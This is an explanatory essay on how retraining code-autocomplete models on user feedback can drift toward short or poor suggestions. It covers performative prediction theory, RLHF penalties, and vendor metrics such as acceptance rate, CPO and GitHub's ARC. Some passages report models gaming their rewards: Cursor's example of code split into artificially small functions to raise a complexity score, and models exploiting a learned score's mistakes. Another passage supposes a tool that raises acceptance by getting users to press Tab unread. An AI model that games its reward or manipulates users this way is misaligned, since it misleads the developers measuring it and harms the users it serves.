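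Many developers also penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. This is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to maximize a reward learned from people's judgments. The training objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The best model under this objective has

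$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Ferbach and colleagues point out that, in the limit of large $K$, $t$ rounds of retraining on users' picks give the same result as RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. If the reward is $\log a(x)$, five rounds of imitating accepted suggestions match one RLHF run with $\beta = 0.2$. With $\beta = 1$, RLHF reaches the same result as one round of imitation, with brackets at 21%, and further training doesn't change it.

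That protection depends on keeping the same reference model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, note that in practice developers may measure the penalty against the previous round's model instead. Each round then reweights the previous round's probabilities by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, five such rounds bring brackets to 86%, the same as if the vendor had imitated the accepted suggestions with no penalty.

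## Why retraining can settle on a poor model and stay there

The selection rule mostly treated a suggestion's chance of acceptance as fixed. But a deployed tool changes its users' habits and the text they write, so each model partly creates the data its successor is trained on. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

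### Stable models and optimal models

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once the vendor deploys that model. The function $\mathcal{D}$, which takes each model to the data it produces, is the distribution map. For an autocomplete tool, it covers both the contexts in which users pause and the way they respond to suggestions. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss, or penalty, on a data point $z$. The performative risk is then

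$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

which is the average loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces.

A model $\theta_{PS}$ is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that $\theta_{PS}$ produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Retraining a stable model returns the same model, so it is a fixed point. A model $\theta_{PO}$ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all, with each model judged on its own data:

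$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathrm{PR}(\theta).$$

A vendor can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once. Checking whether it is optimal is much harder because the vendor would have to know what data every other model would produce (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

The stable model and the optimal one can differ even in a very simple case. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability $0.6 + 0.2f$ when the forecast for heads is $f$, and the loss is the squared error. The stable forecast is 75%, which is exactly right, since $0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.75$. The optimal forecast is 83%. The coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, so the forecast is too high, but its average loss is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast. The higher forecast makes the coin more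 predictable, which reduces the loss by more than the forecast's error adds.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the data don't react too strongly. Their condition uses three constants:

- $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. Changing the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the data by at most $\varepsilon d$.
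- $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change.
- $\gamma$ is the least curvature the loss has as a function of the parameters. A larger $\gamma$ means that the data pin down the best model more firmly.

If two models are a distance $d$ apart, retraining each on its own data gives two models at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)\,d$ apart. When $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, this factor is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

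Without that condition, retraining can keep cycling between models. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

They also limit how far a stable model can be from an optimal one:

$$\|\theta_{PO} - \theta_{PS}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where $L_z$ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. If users barely react to the model, $\varepsilon$ is small and the stable model is close to optimal.

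Neither theorem applies directly to a modern autocomplete model, because a neural network's loss has no guaranteed minimum curvature. No one seems to have measured $\varepsilon$ for such a tool either, and Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had recorded a distribution map from real deployments. The theory can therefore show which kinds of failure are possible, but not how likely they are in a product.

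### Converging to the worst model

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that retraining can meet the convergence condition and still end at the worst possible model. In their counterexample, the data consist of a single value, $z = \varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is

$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\beta\theta z + \frac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2.$$

If $\beta = \gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.75$, and $\theta$ ranges from 0 to 1, retraining must converge because $\varepsilon$ is below $\gamma/\beta = 1$.

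Each round treats the current $z$ as fixed and minimizes $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$, which gives $\theta = z$. But $z$ was 0.75 times the old $\theta$, so retraining shrinks $\theta$ by a quarter every round and converges to 0. To find the performative risk, substitute $z = 0.75\theta$ into the loss:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = -0.75\theta^2 + 0.5\theta^2 = -0.25\theta^2.$$

This is highest at $\theta = 0$, so the stable model is the worst one. The table starts at the best model, $\theta = 1$, and compares each new model's loss on the old data with its loss after deployment.

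| Round | $\theta$ | Loss on the old data | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | −0.250 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.281 | −0.141 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.158 | −0.079 |
| 3 | 0.42 | −0.089 | −0.044 |
| 10 | 0.06 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

In every round, the new model does better on the existing data than the model it replaces. For example, the first retrained model scores −0.281, compared with −0.250 for the original (lower is better). Once deployed, its score worsens to −0.141 because the data have changed.

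With $L_z = 1$, the bound allows a distance of 1.5 between the stable and optimal models. All the models lie within a range of 1, so the bound rules out none of them. Miller and colleagues find that in this example the stable model is the worst whenever $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, which are 0.5 and 1 here. Below 0.5, the stable model is the best.

Retraining could leave an autocomplete tool stuck with a poor model if ambitious suggestions led users to check more carefully, and careful checking made ambitious suggestions more worthwhile. A vendor that treated users' current habits as fixed would make the suggestions a little more modest with each retraining, and users would then check them less. Whether real users respond this way is unknown.

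The vendor could notice this failure, though, because the deployed loss gets worse each round. The drift toward brackets is harder to notice because the acceptance rate rises.

### A toy rule for suggestion length

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each retrained model makes suggestions 80% as long as the previous model's, plus one token. If $\theta$ is the average length in tokens, the rule is

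$$\theta \to 0.8\theta + 1.$$

The average suggestion length falls from 20 tokens to 17, 14.6, 12.7 and 11.1 over the first four rounds, and is 6.6 after ten. It approaches 5, which the rule leaves unchanged because $0.8 \times 5 + 1 = 5$. A tool that started with one-token suggestions would rise toward 5.

The toy rule doesn't take usefulness into account. In the earlier illustration, 15-token suggestions saved users the most effort, but under the rule the average length falls past 15 in the second round and settles at 5, where users save only about half as much. It would still settle at 5 with the better model, whose most useful length was 78 tokens.

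Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes rules of this form, in which retraining replaces a model $m$ with $s + bm$. The term $s$ is the part of people's response that doesn't depend on the model, which he calls the stable signal, and $b$ is the strength of the model's influence. If $b$ is between −1 and 1, retraining converges to $s/(1-b)$. The toy rule has $s = 1$ and $b = 0.8$.

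Hardt reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Miller and colleagues. If clicks on a website depend 90% on how prominently the site displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining eventually ranks items by quality. The initial ranking's influence shrinks by a tenth each round, so it halves in about seven rounds.

But that conclusion assumes that the part of users' responses that doesn't depend on the model reflects quality. In an acceptance log, that part may mostly reflect how easy a suggestion is to accept. Retraining would then recover ease of acceptance just as reliably as it would quality.

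Hardt also shows how to predict the resting point from three successive models. In the toy rule, the average length first falls by 3 tokens and then by 2.4. The ratio of these changes gives $b = 0.8$, so when the average length has fallen only to 14.6 tokens, a vendor could already calculate that it will settle at 5. This works only if $s$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, and they may not if users or other parts of the training process are also changing.

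### Three causes and their remedies

A tool may have settled on five-token suggestions because its target is wrong, because its log no longer contains evidence about longer suggestions, or because users have adapted to short ones. Each cause needs a different remedy.

If the target is wrong, the vendor has to change what it rewards. More data won't help, even data from outside the loop. Hardt considers a language model that learns each round from a mixture of human text and the previous model's unfiltered output. With 10% human text, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by 10% a round and eventually disappears. The earlier bracket example also used 10% human text, but brackets settled at 84% of output because the rest of the data was selected by acceptance.

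Training on fresh data from the current model doesn't fix a flawed training target either. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live responses that come almost entirely from the version being trained, yet it warns that models will exploit flaws in the reward if they can, for instance by splitting code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score.

Missing evidence is a problem even when the target is right. Suppose the target is time saved and the model underestimates how much time long suggestions save. It won't show them, so the log will have no data to correct the estimate. If the model instead overestimates the time they save, it will show them, and the log will provide the data to correct the estimate. The errors that persist are therefore mostly underestimates. Hardt's results don't cover this situation because they rest on the assumption that retraining may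 change how often each context appears but never removes one.

As with filters, the remedy is exploration, which means showing some suggestions that the current model would not normally produce. At Copilot's volume, trying a longer suggestion on one request in 10,000 would give about 6 million trials in 90 days. The vendor might need an older or separate model to write the longer suggestions, because a model trained to stop early may no longer be good at writing them.

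Exploring suggestions is much easier than exploring whole models. Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, notes that one existing method can find the optimal model even when the performative risk has many local minima. But that method has to search the entire parameter space, which is often infeasible. Showing occasional long suggestions measures only how users respond to them now.

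Users who have seen only short suggestions for months may have learned to ignore longer grey text, so their current response to long suggestions may be misleading. Suppose they read 20% of long suggestions at first but would eventually read 60%, with the remaining gap shrinking by a tenth each week. If reading a long suggestion saves 6 seconds on average, showing one saves an average of 1.2 seconds at first and 3.6 seconds eventually. If showing a short suggestion saves 2 seconds throughout, long ones start to save more time only in the fourth week, so a two-week trial would favor short ones.

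Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic theory doesn't specify how long people take to adapt. Drivers may respond to new route recommendations within hours, while loan applicants may take years to work out what a bank's model rewards. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) therefore lets the data depend on the population's previous state as well as the current model. For an autocomplete vendor, the simplest remedy is to keep randomly chosen users on each version long enough for their habits to settle.

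Retraining can also interact with users' adaptation. Wei and colleagues study the case where users' tastes drift toward the model's output. They prove that if the model learns only from users' picks, retraining can settle on any possible output, and any output with a large enough head start takes over, provided users can tell it apart from the others. In their picture experiment, an initial preference for cats instead of airplanes led to mostly pictures of cats.

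The experiment provides little evidence about adaptation itself, because tastes moved only 1% of the way each round, leaving about 82% of the starting preference after 20 rounds. A fixed preference for cats would presumably have led to the same result.

With enough outside data, the result no longer depends on the starting point. When 90% of the pictures were real, the runs that began with airplane and cat preferences ended with similar mixtures. The final mixture then depends on which outside data the vendor chooses and how much it uses, so the vendor still needs to know what a good result would look like.

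A long randomized trial of longer suggestions could help tell the causes apart.

| Cause | What the trial would probably show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Users accept fewer suggestions but save more effort | Reward something closer to usefulness |
| Missing evidence | Longer suggestions do better than the model predicted, from the start | Keep showing some suggestions the model would not choose |
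| Adapted users | Longer suggestions do badly at first and improve over weeks | Run longer trials and add data from outside the loop |

A tool can have both the wrong training target and a log that lacks long suggestions. In that case, showing users more long suggestions without changing the target may only confirm that users accept them less often.

### What live policy gradient training leaves out

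Training on live responses keeps the data current, which is necessary because the policy gradient formula requires suggestions from the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its autocomplete model and collect data for the next training step.

In the notation used earlier, the average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)],$$

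where $x$ is the context, $y$ the suggestion and $R$ the reward from the user's response. Here $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ covers only the contexts. The parameters affect the average through the suggestions and through the contexts that users end up in. If each suggestion counts separately, the usual policy gradient includes only the effect through suggestions. It compares suggestions by how users respond to them at once, and takes the current mix of contexts as given.

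When a user accepts a suggestion that names a variable `ss`, the tool receives its reward immediately. Sun and colleagues found that vague names like this make later completions harder to get right, but the policy gradient for that suggestion doesn't include this later effect. A reward that covers several suggestions in a row, as Cursor's partly does, can capture some of these effects, but it is unlikely to capture a change in users' habits that takes months.

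Collecting new data every two hours lets the vendor see changes after they happen. Each update still ignores the further changes it will cause.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the gradient of the performative risk into two parts. One is the ordinary gradient, with the data held fixed, and the other accounts for how the model shifts the data. In the counterexample with $\varepsilon = 0.75$, they are

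$$\underbrace{0.25\theta}_{\text{data held fixed}} + \underbrace{(-0.75\theta)}_{\text{shift in the data}} = -0.5\theta.$$

Training moves $\theta$ against the gradient, so following the ordinary part lowers $\theta$, while following the full gradient would raise it. Smaller steps or more data wouldn't fix this, because the ordinary part has the wrong sign.

Simulations of reinforcement learning provide some evidence of this problem. *Performative Reinforcement Learning (2022)* introduced a version of the theory in which the deployed model changes both its rewards and the situations it encounters. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents (2024)* found, in experiments with synthetic and partly synthetic data, that one stable solution was a fixed point of ordinary policy gradient training and that stable solutions did significantly worse than optimal ones.

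Methods for reaching the optimum are hard to apply to a large model. Izzo and colleagues estimate the missing part by comparing how the data changed across recent deployments. Their method needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which rules out models with billions of parameters. A vendor might instead vary a few settings that users notice, such as average length and the display threshold, and measure how users' habits change. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their method reaches the optimum in a reasonable number of steps, but only under conditions that limit how strongly the environment reacts and ensure that every situation keeps coming up.

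A similar term is missing when a vendor trains a model on a learned preference score and periodically retrains the score. Gauthier and colleagues show that standard training ignores how the model's outputs will change the next version of the score. In their analysis, the model exploits the score's mistakes, and the resulting data reinforce those mistakes. Adding a penalty for influencing the score improved results in their tests with a small language model. But they assume a fixed set of prompts, so the penalty doesn't account for changes in what users write.

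All of these methods are meant to improve results on a given target. If that target is acceptance, reaching the true optimum could make the tool worse. In the earlier illustration with strict users, a method that found the optimum for acceptance would move the tool from five-token suggestions to single tokens, which take users more effort than they save.

Accounting for the model's influence on users could make this worse. The optimal forecast for the coin did better by making the coin more predictable. Similarly, a tool optimized for long-run acceptance could raise its acceptance rate by getting users into the habit of pressing Tab without reading.

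## Why vendors began to count the characters users keep

Users who press Tab without reading often have to delete or rewrite the text afterwards. The acceptance rate doesn't reflect this, because a suggestion counts as a success the moment the user accepts it. In early 2022, during Copilot's technical preview, GitHub's researchers were already tracking how much of the accepted text users kept. To their surprise, the acceptance rate matched users' sense of their own productivity better than any of these measures did.

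### The case for the acceptance rate

For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 Copilot users and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated their agreement with twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot," on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the ratings into one score for perceived productivity.

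The researchers checked whether each accepted suggestion survived after 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 5 minutes and 10 minutes. They counted it as unchanged if it was still in the file exactly as accepted, and as mostly unchanged if the user had altered less than about a third of it, measured in single-character insertions, deletions and replacements.

The acceptance rate had the highest correlation with perceived productivity, at 0.24. The correlation was 0.06 for the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after 30 seconds, and zero for the share still unchanged after 10 minutes. Ziegler and colleagues' explanation is that coding is more than typing. A suggestion that gives the user something to rework may help as much as, or more than, an obvious line that the user keeps.

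This is the strongest evidence for the acceptance rate, and it comes from people doing their everyday work. But it is weaker evidence against survival than it seems, because the low correlations come from dividing by the number of accepted suggestions. Suppose two users each see 100 suggestions. One accepts 40 and keeps 30, while the other accepts 5 and keeps all 5. The survival share is 75% for the first user and 100% for the second, although the first kept six times as many suggestions. When the researchers instead divided the number of suggestions mostly unchanged after 30 seconds by the number shown, the correlation was 0.23, almost the same as for the acceptance rate.

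A correlation of 0.24 also means that differences in acceptance rate account for only about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. And the survey compared people who all used the same model. Those who liked Copilot may have accepted more of its suggestions. A vendor choosing between two models needs to know whether the one with the higher acceptance rate would make the same people more productive, which this comparison can't show.

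Ziegler and colleagues warn that cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other would probably raise the acceptance rate, with little or no benefit to users. They consider the rate useful for comparing small changes to a model, but they don't recommend it as the only measure of quality.

### Feeling productive and working faster

People can feel more productive without getting more done. Ziegler and colleagues cite a small experiment in which programmers were enthusiastic about Copilot but didn't finish their tasks any faster with it.

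Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, measured both impressions and speed. They gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Some had no AI help, some had autocomplete and some had a chat assistant. The groups with AI used several models.

Participants accepted 9% of the autocomplete suggestions from the smaller of the two CodeLlama models and 5% of those from the larger one, which they also rated as less helpful. People with no AI averaged 400 seconds per task. Those using the larger model took 64 seconds less, while those using the smaller one took 10 seconds more. A vendor choosing between the two by acceptance rate would have picked the smaller model, even though it saved no time.

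The result is only suggestive, because neither the 64-second saving nor the gap between the two acceptance rates was statistically significant, and the times combine autocomplete with chat. The clearest sign of the larger model's advantage comes from chat, where its users were 23% faster than the smaller model's. The larger model's autocomplete may really have been poor, since users complained in 54% of the survey responses about it that the suggestions lacked context. The best of the three autocomplete models, GPT-3.5, also had both the highest acceptance rate, at 15%, and the largest time saving, at 78 seconds.

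How often accepted suggestions stayed in the code matched the time savings better than acceptance rate did. When Mozannar and colleagues checked accepted suggestions after 15, 30 and 60 seconds, those from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama were still in the code more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama. But assuming the three models showed similar numbers of suggestions, users accepted only about 90 from the larger CodeLlama, so there is little data for this comparison.

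A high acceptance rate may also mean that users aren't checking. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students in an introductory programming course an autocomplete tool that sometimes suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as `count--` where the student needed `count++`. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also tended to accept more of the wrong lines (a correlation of 0.73). Their code did not tend to pass more tests (a correlation of −0.10), although with so few students the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.17.

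Part of the 0.73 correlation is unavoidable, because someone who accepts nearly every suggestion will also accept the wrong lines. It still shows that users can accept many suggestions without judging them correct. Hutchison and colleagues had already excluded suggestions that students edited or deleted immediately after pressing Tab, which were about half of all Tab presses. Checking only whether a suggestion survived the first few moments would therefore have missed many of the wrong lines.

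Users' impressions can also be too coarse to tell two models apart. Microsoft's engineers asked roughly 200 frequent users to compare a week of using Copilot's new model to the weeks before. Of the 25 who answered, 22 had noticed no difference. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that suggestions appeared 11% faster in a separate randomized experiment with the new model and client.

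### Accepting first and checking later

Experienced programmers also put off checking. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes how the 21 programmers mentioned earlier labeled their own coding sessions. One label was for accepting a suggestion without fully checking it, intending to do so later. The programmers used this label 61 times and accepted roughly 350 suggestions in total.

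Some of them wanted to read the code in the editor's normal colors instead of grey. Others wanted to see what Copilot would suggest next, since it sometimes offered code one line at a time. A line that ends with an open bracket, or calls a function that doesn't exist yet, is hard to judge until more of the code appears.

Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted in this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Suggestions in the two groups were about the same length, so length doesn't explain the difference.

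Putting off the check also hides how much time it takes. For these suggestions, the average time was 3.3 seconds before acceptance, but 15.2 seconds when the checking that programmers did afterwards was included. A vendor that based its display threshold on the first figure would greatly underestimate how much of the user's time a suggestion takes.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that users inflate acceptance rates when they accept suggestions first and check them later. They recommend counting the accepted suggestions that users keep for a set time, such as 10 minutes.

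In the usage data from Ziegler and colleagues' survey, on average 86% of the suggestions a user accepted were mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, 77% after 5 minutes and 76% after 10 minutes. Users therefore deleted or substantially rewrote about a quarter of what they accepted within 10 minutes, nearly all of it in the first 5. A check at 30 seconds catches a little over half of these changes.

Because Ansible Lightspeed's users also deleted or rewrote many accepted suggestions, its developers defined a strong acceptance rate, which counts a suggestion only if the user

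- accepts it and doesn't delete it afterwards,
- edits less than half of it, and
- leaves its critical parts alone.

The critical part of an Ansible task is the module name, which determines what the task does. If the module is wrong, the settings that follow it are probably wrong too.

This definition produced the 49.1% rate mentioned earlier. Users deleted about 70% of the suggestions it excludes. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* suggests that some users found grey text hard to review, so they accepted the suggestion, read it and then deleted it. Others may have been trying out different prompts.

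Strong acceptance can also exclude good suggestions. Users changed the module name in 1,710 of the suggestions they accepted. In 346 of these, they replaced the module's full name with a shorter name for the same module, often changing little else. These suggestions were right, but they count as rejections in the strong acceptance rate.

### From counting suggestions to counting characters

Survival measures correct for careless acceptance, but they don't remove the bias toward short suggestions and may strengthen it. In an earlier example, users accepted a one-character bracket 80% of the time and a 120-character block 25% of the time. Suppose they keep every bracket they accept but delete half of the blocks. The bracket's acceptance rate is about 3 times the block's, but the share of shown brackets that survive is more than 6 times the share of shown blocks that do.

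Counting characters reverses the ranking. For every 100 suggestions of each kind, users keep 80 characters from the brackets and 1,500 from the blocks.

Meta's multi-line suggestions show why a vendor might count characters. They supplied 42% of the accepted characters, but the acceptance rate didn't reflect this. The 42% share doesn't measure the benefit to users, though, because some multi-line suggestions replaced single-line ones. The share of keystrokes saved by single-line suggestions fell from 9% to 8% after the launch. The rise in the total share of keystrokes saved is better evidence that developers benefited.

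The acceptance rate can even fall when a tool improves. In another experiment, Dunay and colleagues cut the median time to generate a suggestion by 29%. Developers saw 26% more suggestions but accepted only 17% more, so the acceptance rate fell. The researchers think the faster model was showing suggestions at moments when developers were less likely to accept them, such as just after they had rejected a suggestion and typed one more character.

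The coding assistant Codeium proposed a measure that would register this change as an improvement. Codeium's *The Golden Metrics* defines characters per opportunity (CPO) as a product of five factors:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{CPO} ={}& \frac{\text{attempts}}{\text{opportunities}} \times \frac{\text{shown}}{\text{attempts}} \times \frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{shown}} \\
&\times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{accepted}} \times \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{token}}.
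\end{aligned}
$$

An opportunity is any action in the editor after which the tool could make a suggestion, such as typing a character. The third factor is the acceptance rate. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the number of accepted characters divided by the number of opportunities.

Suppose that over 1,000 opportunities a tool shows 100 suggestions, and the user accepts 30 of them, averaging 40 characters each. The acceptance rate is 30% and the number of accepted characters per opportunity (CPO) is 1.2. If the vendor adds a filter that leaves 50 suggestions, and the user accepts 22 of the same average length, the acceptance rate rises to 44% but CPO falls to 0.88. The fall doesn't prove that the user is worse off, because CPO doesn't include the time saved by not having to read the 50 hidden suggestions.

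Codeium says it used CPO to evaluate a model with 60% more parameters. The larger model raised the acceptance rate by several percentage points, but it was slower, so fewer suggestions appeared in time and CPO did not improve. Engineers had to make the model faster before the company could benefit from its better suggestions.

Codeium also uses CPO to argue that its product is better than its rivals'. It claims that Copilot raised its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions and that Tabnine did so by keeping its suggestions short, but it gives no measurements to support either claim. Its claim that nobody can game CPO is wrong, because the measure counts text that users accept and then delete.

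In Ziegler and colleagues' data, perceived productivity had a correlation of 0.24 with the acceptance rate and 0.19 with accepted characters per opportunity, a measure similar to CPO. Codeium doesn't dispute that users notice acceptances more than characters. It says they get a small thrill from pressing Tab, and that it would give up a little CPO for a large increase in the acceptance rate.

Other measures, such as JetBrains' ratio of completed code, divide by the amount of text written, which adjusts for some people coding more than others. De Moor and colleagues also track the acceptance rate, citing Ziegler and colleagues' finding.

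Published figures of this kind are hard to compare because companies calculate them differently. Codeium reports that its tool writes 44.6% of its users' new code, while *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports 8% for the first version of Meta's tool. Codeium traces each character of new code in the codebase to its origin, so text that users delete doesn't count. Meta compared the length of accepted suggestions with the number of characters developers typed, leaving out large pastes.

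### GitHub's change of measure

In October 2025, GitHub said it had optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It had since realized that this could favor "a high volume of simple and short suggestions", and developers had told it the results didn't reflect what they needed. It therefore also began to optimize for other measures, including accepted and retained characters (ARC).

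This is the clearest statement by a vendor that optimizing for acceptance rate can lead to short suggestions. But GitHub describes a risk and gives no figures showing that Copilot's suggestions had become shorter or simpler. It also doesn't say how it optimized for acceptance. It may have trained the model on acceptances, or it may have used the rate to choose between models and adjust display thresholds.

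Microsoft's engineers published the exact definition of ARC in 2026, in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. ARC is the average number of characters per user that the user accepted and had not reverted after a set time, either 30 seconds or 5 minutes. The engineers cap each user's total at 35,000 characters before averaging. For $N$ users and a time window $w$,

$$\text{ARC}_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} \min\Bigl(35{,}000,\ \sum_i c_{ui}(w)\Bigr),$$

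where $c_{ui}(w)$ is the number of characters from user $u$'s $i$-th accepted suggestion that the user has not reverted by time $w$. If someone accepts a 40-character line and a 120-character block, then undoes the block after a minute, they contribute 160 characters to the 30-second figure and 40 to the 5-minute figure.

The cap presumably keeps a few very heavy users from dominating the average. Users in the 2022 survey accepted an average of about 26,000 characters each over four weeks, but one accepted 320,000. Most of Copilot's experiments last one or two weeks, so at 2022 rates the cap would affect only people who accept far more than average.

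Apart from the cap, ARC is the product of four quantities:

$$\text{ARC} = S \times a \times L \times r.$$

Here $S$ is the number of suggestions shown per user, $a$ is the acceptance rate, $L$ is the average length of an accepted suggestion and $r$ is the share of accepted characters that users keep. Hiding suggestions lowers ARC unless the other three factors make up for the loss. If a tool halves the length of its suggestions, it has to offset the change with a higher acceptance rate or by showing more suggestions.

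The formula also helps interpret GitHub's 2025 results, in which a new model increased ARC by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If GitHub was already averaging ARC per user, the other three factors together rose by only about 7% (1.20 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.07). Users may have accepted longer suggestions or kept more of them. They may also have seen more suggestions, because the new model responded 35% faster, and at Meta faster responses meant developers saw more. The 20% increase therefore doesn't prove that Copilot's suggestions became longer.

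ARC corrects for more than the other measures do, but a vendor can still raise any of them without helping users.

| Measure | What it corrects for | What can raise it without helping users |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Differences in how many suggestions users see | Hiding or shortening suggestions |
| Share of accepted suggestions that survive | Deletions and edits after acceptance | Offering only obvious code |
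| Strong acceptance rate | Deletions, heavy edits and changes to critical parts | Offering only obvious code |
| Characters per opportunity | Hidden, late and short suggestions | Long suggestions that users accept and then delete |
| Share of code written by the tool | Differences in how much people write | Wordier code |
| Multi-line share of accepted characters | Equal credit for short and long suggestions | Worse single-line suggestions |
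| Accepted and retained characters | Hidden and short suggestions, and later deletions | Wordier code that users keep, or more frequent interruptions |

No published study shows that ARC tracks productivity better than the acceptance rate does, and the 2022 survey gives some reason for doubt. Accepted characters per hour had a correlation of only 0.16 with perceived productivity, and the average length of accepted suggestions had almost none. However, the survey didn't count retained characters, and it measured users' impressions rather than their speed. Adding characters per hour to the acceptance rate did slightly improve Ziegler and colleagues' prediction, which is a reason to use both.

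In 2025, GitHub listed acceptance rate, ARC, response times and the share of completions shown among the measures it uses in randomized experiments. The 2026 technical report gives the numbers of shown and accepted suggestions per user instead of their ratio, which makes it easier to tell when a tool is merely showing fewer suggestions. It also covers dismissals and the number of users who accept suggestions on at least two different days. The engineers require a new model to achieve its intended improvement without a statistically significant decline in the other measures they monitor. ARC and the number of accepted suggestions did not always rise or fall together.

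The dashboards that GitHub gives corporate customers show the acceptance rate for code completions and the number of lines that Copilot adds, but not ARC. A manager who uses them to judge whether Copilot is worth paying for can't see how much of the accepted code developers kept.

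## How developers have trained models to finish their suggestions

Microsoft's engineers saw a warning sign in ARC in 2026, when they tried to do without Copilot's separate completion model. At the time, Copilot used three models: one for ghost text at the cursor, one for nearby edits and one for edits further away. The engineers wanted a single model and had already combined the two edit models. Since the combined model could also write ghost text, they tested whether it could replace the completion model without more training.

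According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, users without the completion model in a randomized experiment accepted 22.45% fewer suggestions than users who still had it, and their ARC after 30 seconds was 18.99% lower. Completion accounts for more than 70% of Copilot's opportunities to suggest something. The completion model was also hard to match on ARC because GitHub had optimized its 2025 version partly for that measure.

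### Did users accept promising starts?

The engineers noticed that the combined model wrote shorter ghost text. They hypothesized that developers were accepting a promising start, then rewriting or removing it because the rest of the code was missing.

The experiment doesn't confirm this. If users had been accepting fragments and deleting them, ARC should have fallen by a larger percentage than the number of accepted suggestions. It fell by slightly less, so each accepted suggestion left about 4% more text in place (0.8101 ÷ 0.7755 ≈ 1.04). Both estimates have margins of error above 11 percentage points, so the true change could be a decrease. The clearest result is that users accepted fewer suggestions, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

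The short suggestions probably had little to do with optimizing for acceptance. After the engineers converted old training examples to the combined model's output format, those examples sometimes led the model to make smaller, more incremental edits. Ghost text also made up only about a third of the edits in the model's reinforcement learning data.

### Longer examples and a completeness check

To get longer suggestions, the engineers had a language model find ghost text that was short or incomplete and rewrite it as a complete suggestion. This produced 908 examples. They included each one ten times, so the rewritten examples made up about 5% of the training data.

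Most of the other new examples came from existing models, including 40,000 from the completion model that the engineers wanted to replace. Together, the additions raised ghost text from 32% to 66% of the edits in the data. The grader used these examples only as references for what a good response looked like, so the new model didn't have to copy them word for word.

The engineers also added a second language model to judge completeness. It identifies the unit of code the programmer seems to want, then checks whether the suggestion is at least as complete as the reference. For instance, it rejects a function signature if the reference also has the body, or a test that lacks its assertion. If this judge rejects a suggestion, the reward is 0, regardless of the main judge's output.

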